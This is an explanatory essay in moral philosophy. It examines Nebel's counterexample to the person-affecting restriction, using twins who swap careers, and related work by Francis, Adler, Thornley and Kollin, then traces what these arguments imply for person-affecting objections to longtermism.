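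At least one view of this kind is consistent. On this view, X is at least as good as Y if and only if X is at least as good for every person. This ranking satisfies transitivity, minimal Pareto, relative anonymity and the restriction. It is not very attractive, because it leaves two distributions unranked whenever one person gains and another loses, but a defender could try to add more comparisons.

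*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) adopts relative anonymity, under the name "Permutation Invariance", for a different reason, namely that full anonymity conflicts with Strong Pareto in infinite populations. That conflict can't arise when there are only two people.

The drawback of calling C and C′ incommensurable is clearest if we imagine a treatment that would cure both twins of asthma but would also accidentally lead each into the other's career. The defender has to deny that the result would be better. The same is true if the treatment cures a million pairs of twins, or if the improvements are larger, as long as each person's two lives remain incommensurable.

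The defender can reply that she is being impartial, since she ranks neither C nor C′ above the other. She can add that they are incommensurable because each twin's life in C is incommensurable with her life in C′. But when the twins swap, Cat loses 6 units of understanding and gains 6 of creative achievement, while the reverse happens to Dana. These changes cancel out on any weighting that we apply to both twins. It is then hard to see what could make the two distributions incommensurable, unless it matters in itself that Cat is the philosopher.

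Rejecting minimal anonymity would also take the restriction away from its utilitarian origins. Nebel says that it would separate maximising total welfare from maximising the balance of benefits over harms, which philosophers usually treat as equivalent aims when the same people exist. But the weightings suggest that the two aims differ only if we first ask whether each twin benefits on all the weightings and then try to combine the answers. If we instead add up the twins' gains and losses on each weighting, the balance in D is always 2, the same as the rise in total welfare.

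### From nonidentity to anonymity

Some defenders of the restriction can't reject minimal anonymity so easily, because it follows from what they think about the nonidentity problem. Francis (2021), in *Anonymity and Non-Identity Cases*, starts from the judgement that it is better to create a better-off person than a different, worse-off one, whoever else exists, as long as the others are unaffected. If so, he argues, it makes no difference which of two people we create when their lives would be equally good. The slightest improvement to either life would make it better to create that person, which is strong evidence that the alternatives are equally good. On the resulting view, which he calls the Non-Identity Principle, one life is at least as good as another if and only if adding it to any population of other people is at least as good as adding the other life.

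To prove that populations with the same welfare levels are equally good, Francis replaces people one at a time with new people at the same levels. Each replacement produces an equally good population, so by transitivity the original population and the entirely new one are equally good. We can turn any two populations with the same levels into the same population of new people, so those two are also equally good.

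For Cat and Dana, one extra person is enough. Call her Fay.

| Distribution | Cat | Dana | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | x | y | does not exist |
| Fay replaces Cat | does not exist | y | x |
| Cat replaces Dana | y | does not exist | x |
| Dana replaces Fay (C′) | y | x | does not exist |

Each line replaces one person with another at the same level, so all four distributions are equally good. We never have to compare x with y, so the proof works even though they are incommensurable.

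Some philosophers reconcile the restriction with the judgement about Ann and Beth by saying that existence can be better for a person than nonexistence. If they accept the Non-Identity Principle in general, they must also accept minimal anonymity, unless they reject transitivity or think that comparisons depend on which options are available.

Other defenders of the restriction reject the Non-Identity Principle. Francis has a separate argument against them, based on the following case.

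| Distribution | Adam | Steve | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 60 | 80 | does not exist |
| K | 60 | does not exist | 40 |
| L | 80 | 60 | does not exist |

Suppose we deny that J is better than K, because J is no better for Adam and we can't compare existence with nonexistence for Steve or Eve. J and L contain the same people and the same welfare levels, so it is natural to call them equally good. By transitivity, L is then not better than K either. But L gives Adam 20 more units of welfare than K and contains Steve at 60 instead of Eve at 40, so it would be very strange if L were not better.

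Francis also describes a larger version. In one future, the seven billion present people have 80 units of welfare each, and seven billion future people have 60 each. In another, the present people have 60 each, and a different seven billion future people have 40 each. If replacing lives at 40 with the same number of lives at 80 never makes things better, the same reasoning implies that the first future is not better than the second.

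A defender of the restriction can avoid these conclusions by denying that J and L are equally good. Relative anonymity then allows L to be better than K while J is not, as long as J and L are incommensurable. But J and L don't involve lives that are hard to compare, such as those of a philosopher and an artist. The defender would have to say that two distributions are incommensurable merely because Adam has 60 and Steve 80 in one, and the reverse in the other. That is much harder to believe than the corresponding claim about Cat and Dana.

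## What does the argument do to person-affecting objections to longtermism?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, or in stronger forms the top one. The case for it rests partly on how many people the future could contain. Thornley illustrates this in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* with two ways of donating $4,500. Donating it to the Against Malaria Foundation would save a child, who would live another 70 good years. Donating it to the Nuclear Threat Initiative would raise the probability that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion good lives of 70 years each, the second donation adds ten lives, or 700 years, in expectation.

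A natural reply is that these 700 years don't count in the same way, because the child already exists, but nearly all the people who would live the additional years may never exist. Thornley traces this kind of reply to the person-affecting restriction and to a second claim, which he calls Existence Anticomparativism, that existing can't be better for a person than not existing.

The person-affecting restriction and Existence Anticomparativism together imply that adding happy people does not in itself make the world better. Suppose two futures contain the same present people, equally well off, but the second also contains a billion happy descendants. The second future is no better for the present people, and Existence Anticomparativism implies that it is no better for the descendants either. Since it is better for nobody, the restriction implies that it is not better overall.

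The same reasoning applies if the present people have to make sacrifices for the descendants. In what Thornley calls the Good Future, ten billion people per century live wonderful lives for a billion years. In the Short Future, humanity dies out about a century from now, soon after the present generation has lived out its life. Suppose we can make the Good Future more likely only by reducing our own lives from wonderful to barely worth living. If we rank options by expected total welfare, we have to make this sacrifice even when it raises the probability by less than one in a million. But the two claims imply that the Good Future with this sacrifice would not be better than the Short Future without it, even if the sacrifice were certain to bring the Good Future about, because everyone now alive would lose and no one would gain.

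The choice between the two donations is less straightforward because preventing a nuclear war might save some people who are alive today. The restriction is only a necessary condition, so it does not rule out that an outcome is better overall if that outcome is better for at least one person. To defend the malaria donation, a critic of longtermism needs a further claim about how little value future lives add when someone else gains.

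### What survives without the restriction

Nebel's paper does not mention longtermism. It bears on the objection because the general restriction entails the fixed-population one. If D is better than C but not better for either Cat or Dana, then the fixed-population restriction is false, and so is the general restriction, which is the objection's first premise.

The objection's conclusion could still be true. C and D contain the same two people, so comparing them doesn't directly show anything about the value of adding people. A critic could replace the restriction with the narrower claim that adding people without affecting anyone else never makes the world better, which is compatible with Nebel's premises. But the critic can no longer derive this claim from the general idea that an improvement must be better for someone, and by itself the claim is little more than the conclusion the objection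 was meant to establish.

At least one person-affecting view already does without the restriction. Bader (2022), in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, complains that impersonal theories treat people as "mere containers of impersonal good". On Bader's view, as Thornley summarises it, we rank populations of the same size by their total welfare, while populations of different sizes are incommensurable. This view can accept that D is better than C, provided that we can compare their totals. It also allows us to prefer the happier person in the nonidentity problem, but it still implies that adding someone never makes the world better.

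The drawback is that populations of different sizes can't be compared, however good or bad the lives in them are. Adding one person in constant agony to a happy world, for instance, does not make it worse. Adler thinks such widespread incommensurability would be enough reason to reject a theory.

Other person-affecting views are about what we ought to do, not which outcomes are better, so a counterexample about betterness doesn't refute them. On harm-minimisation views, for example, we ought to minimise the amount by which people's welfare falls short of what it could have been, and nobody is harmed in an outcome where she doesn't exist. But in the case of the twins, supporters of these views still have to say whether, if we choose C, Cat's life as a philosopher with asthma falls short of the life she could have had as a healthy artist.

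### Total welfare and the balance of benefits

An idea about why total welfare matters also supports the objection. Suppose that the same people exist whatever we do and that every life has a precise welfare level. If Cat's welfare changes from *a* to *a*′ and Dana's from *b* to *b*′, the balance of benefits over harms is (*a*′ − *a*) + (*b*′ − *b*). This equals the change in total welfare, (*a*′ + *b*′) − (*a* + *b*). So maximising total welfare is the same as maximising the balance of benefits over harms.

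A critic of longtermism can therefore say that total welfare matters only as a record of how much people have benefited. New people raise the total, but if existence can't benefit anyone, they don't raise the balance of benefits. Those who think existence can be a benefit will answer that maximizing total welfare and maximizing the balance of benefits also coincide when new people are added. If nonexistence counts as zero, a new person's benefit equals her whole welfare. Nebel cites Nils Holtug for the claim that the two aims coincide on this assumption.

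Nebel argues that, because of incommensurability, increasing total welfare and increasing the balance of benefits can be different aims even if existence is a benefit. Total welfare depends only on which lives people lead, while the balance of benefits also depends on who leads them. D contains better lives than C, but neither twin gains or loses. If D is still better, then total welfare is not just a record of benefits to particular people, and the critic needs another reason to ignore increases that come from new people.

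The critic can resist this by adding up gains and losses separately under each weighting, which lets the critic keep both aims. D is then better because of how it affects Cat and Dana, even though we can't say which of them benefits.

### The claims model

Adler develops a person-affecting theory that is compatible with this answer. He calls a theory narrowly person-affecting if the comparison between two outcomes depends on people's gains and losses of welfare. This is a claim about what makes outcomes better, and it doesn't include the restriction.

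To make the idea precise, he assigns each person a "claim" between any two outcomes. Someone who is better off in X than in Y has a claim to X over Y. Her claim is null if she is equally well off in both, and incommensurable if her lives in X and Y are incommensurable. Four rules then determine how claims affect the ranking of outcomes.

- **Supervenience:** if the pattern of claims is the same in two comparisons, the outcomes compare in the same way.
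- **Claims as Pro Tanto Moral Considerations:** if someone has a claim to X over Y, X is better, unless someone else has a claim to Y over X or an incommensurable claim.
- **Two Person Conflicts:** if two people have opposing claims and everyone else is equally well off either way, the stronger claim wins. Equally strong claims make the outcomes equally good, and claims of incommensurable strength make them incommensurable.
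- **Equal Balance:** if two people with incommensurable claims simply exchange welfare levels, and everyone else is equally well off either way, the outcomes are equally good.

These rules imply that all permutations of levels within a finite, fixed population are equally good. If two people swap equal levels, nobody gains or loses. If one level is higher, each person has a claim to the outcome in which she gets it. The claims are equally strong, because both people would start from the same lower level and gain the same amount. (This assumes that desert doesn't affect the strength of claims, as Adler argues separately.) If the levels are incommensurable, Equal Balance applies. A series of such swaps can produce any permutation, so by transitivity all permutations are equally good.

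Adler's defence of Equal Balance assumes that incommensurability arises from disagreement between permissible rankings. When the twins Cat and Dana exchange lives, one gains exactly what the other loses, so on every weighting their claims are either equally strong and opposed or both null. Adler acknowledges that the case for Equal Balance is less clear if incommensurability has some other source.

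The rules also explain why he must drop the restriction when some lives are incommensurable. Equal Balance can replace minimal anonymity in Nebel's derivation, and Claims as Pro Tanto Moral Considerations can replace minimal Pareto. At each step we consider only what the twins gain or lose, but we end up preferring an outcome that is better for neither of them.

In this respect the model remains person-affecting. The ingredients of Cat's life determine her welfare and her claim before we weigh that claim against Dana's. We don't pool everyone's understanding and then everyone's creative achievement. Adler considers this part of respecting the separateness of persons.

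Nebel's preferred person-affecting view is no obstacle to longtermism, because it allows us to compare existence with nonexistence. He assumes that for each person there is a possible life exactly as good for her as never existing, and he gives her nonexistence the same welfare level as that life. Someone whose life is better than that has a claim to the outcome in which she exists. If nobody else has an opposing or incommensurable claim, adding her makes the world better. So a theory can give up the restriction, still be person-affecting, and count future people's lives as a reason to avoid extinction.

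### Two ways of keeping the objection

A critic who accepts that D is better than C could retreat to a weaker version of the restriction, and there are two obvious candidates. The assessment here applies Nebel's case and Adler's account of nonexistence to the debate about longtermism, but neither philosopher makes this argument.

Critics of longtermism could respond by limiting the restriction to variable-population cases. They could then agree with Nebel about the twins and still deny that adding happy people makes the world better. In the nonidentity case, Beth's happier life still wouldn't make B better than A. The objection to longtermism would be as strong as before, but it would still have the implausible implication that a future of excellent lives is no better than a future of hellish ones lived by different people.

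This retreat looks arbitrary, since it is hard to see why the requirement that an improvement be better for someone should apply only when the population changes. The following case makes the problem worse. Let *z* be any welfare level, and suppose that one distribution includes a stranger, Gil, and the other includes a different stranger, Hal, in his place.

| Distribution | Cat | Dana | Gil | Hal |
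|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | x | y | z | does not exist |
| N | y+ | x+ | does not exist | z |

For the twins, the move from M to N is exactly like the move from C to D. But Hal replaces Gil in N, so the population varies and the confined restriction applies. N is not better for Cat or Dana. If existence can't be better than nonexistence, N is not better for Hal either. So N is not better than M, even though D may be better than C.

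It is hard to believe that replacing one stranger with another who is equally well off could cancel the improvement in the twins' lives. The example is realistic, because most large choices affect who will be born. Curing two people of asthma and changing their careers would change whom they meet and when, and eventually which children other people conceive. The confined restriction is therefore compatible with Nebel's verdict only in cases that hardly ever occur.

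The second retreat keeps a single principle for all cases but weakens it, so that one distribution can be better than another only if it is better for someone on some permissible weighting. D passes this test because Cat gains if understanding has a weight of 0.3. N passes for the same reason, regardless of who else exists.

Whether added lives can pass depends on how we understand nonexistence. Adler points out that if existence and nonexistence are incommensurable, they are incommensurable in a different way from two careers. Some permissible weightings of understanding and creative achievement rank the philosopher's life above the artist's, and others rank it below. But if we can't compare existence with nonexistence at all, no weighting makes Beth's life better for her than never existing, because a person who never exists has no level of understanding or creative achievement.

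The weakened restriction therefore still implies that adding happy lives does not in itself make an outcome better. If a billion happy descendants are added to a population and no one else is affected, nobody gains on any weighting, so the larger population is not better. The same is true of replacing Ann with Beth. The stricter principle, which requires that someone gain on every permissible weighting, also rules out both changes as improvements, because any change that fails the weaker test fails the stricter one.

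This second retreat is much more plausible than the first because it explains why the twins differ from possible descendants without making the verdict depend on whether some stranger has been replaced. So a critic of longtermism can accept Nebel's counterexample and restore the objection by slightly changing the first premise.

The older difficulties remain. If nonexistence cannot be ranked on any weighting, a miserable life is not worse for someone than never existing. The weakened restriction therefore implies that a future full of misery is not worse than an empty one, provided that present people fare the same in both. Many person-affecting theorists avoid this by counting the welfare of additional people when their lives are bad but not when they are good, but they then need a separate reason for treating the two differently. And if Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right that existing can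 be better for a person than not existing, the restriction allows that adding happy descendants can make a future better. In that case, neither retreat supports the objection.

### Setting people aside

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to argue for helping people in the near term, without assuming that additional people don't count. It starts from the difficulty of predicting the distant effects of what we do. One of its examples is a choice between funding the Against Malaria Foundation and funding the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Saving lives may affect population growth, and through it the depletion of resources, but these effects are very hard to estimate. In a simplified version of the example, the value for future generations is −100 if resources are depleted and 50 if they are not. The probability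 of depletion is 0.3 if we fund wishes, but could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 if we fund malaria nets. (The paper's own range starts at 0.3, but then funding wishes would be at least as good for future generations at every probability in the range, so the comparison would not be indeterminate.) The expected values are as follows.

| Beneficiary | Malaria nets | Wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
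| Critically ill child | 0 | 1 |
| Future generations | between −70 and 20 | 5 |
| Total | between −60 and 30 | 6 |

We can't tell from the totals which donation is better. Under "bottom-up bracketing", we set aside every beneficiary for whom the comparison is indeterminate and add up the rest. This excludes future generations, and the malaria nets come out ahead by 10 to 1. Kollin and colleagues think we are generally more clueless about distant beneficiaries than about near ones, so bracketing favours near-term aid over longtermism.

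We can apply bottom-up bracketing to Cat and Dana by using permissible weightings in place of permissible probabilities. It is indeterminate whether D is better for Cat, and likewise for Dana, so we set both aside. That leaves nobody, so C and D are unranked by definition. The method therefore implies, as the person-affecting restriction does, that D is not better, so anyone who accepts Nebel's verdict that D is better has a reason to reject the method.

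Kollin and colleagues recognise the problem in a case of their own. They imagine two options and two possible states of the world, with no information about how likely each state is. Switching from the first option to the second changes three people's welfare as follows.

| Person | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −1 |
| Second | −10 | +20 |
| Third | +20 | −10 |
| Total | +9 | +9 |

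The second option has a higher total in both states. But the comparison is indeterminate for the second and third people, so bottom-up bracketing sets them aside and recommends the first option for a gain of one unit. Without the first person, the case has the same pattern as Cat and Dana, with two states instead of two ingredients of welfare. A footnote makes this connection and cites an unpublished paper in which Kollin uses an analogous case against the fixed-population restriction.

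For this reason, they prefer "top-down bracketing", which looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries whose welfare, taken together, gives a determinate comparison. Cat and Dana form such a group, since their combined welfare rises by 2 on every weighting. Top-down bracketing therefore ranks D above C. It still favours the malaria nets in the adapted donation example. The two children together form the largest group with a determinate ranking, because the ranking is indeterminate for every group that includes future generations.

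Suppose that a policy would definitely raise the total welfare of future generations, but that for each future person it is indeterminate whether the policy is better for them. Bottom-up bracketing would ignore all of these people, whereas top-down bracketing can count them together. A critic of longtermism therefore has to show that we are clueless about the effects on future people as a group, not just that we can't identify anyone in the distant future whom we would benefit.

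Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism, doubt that any plausible degree of uncertainty undermines the case for it. Kollin and colleagues think this is overconfident, because efforts to prevent a catastrophe can backfire. Reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon.
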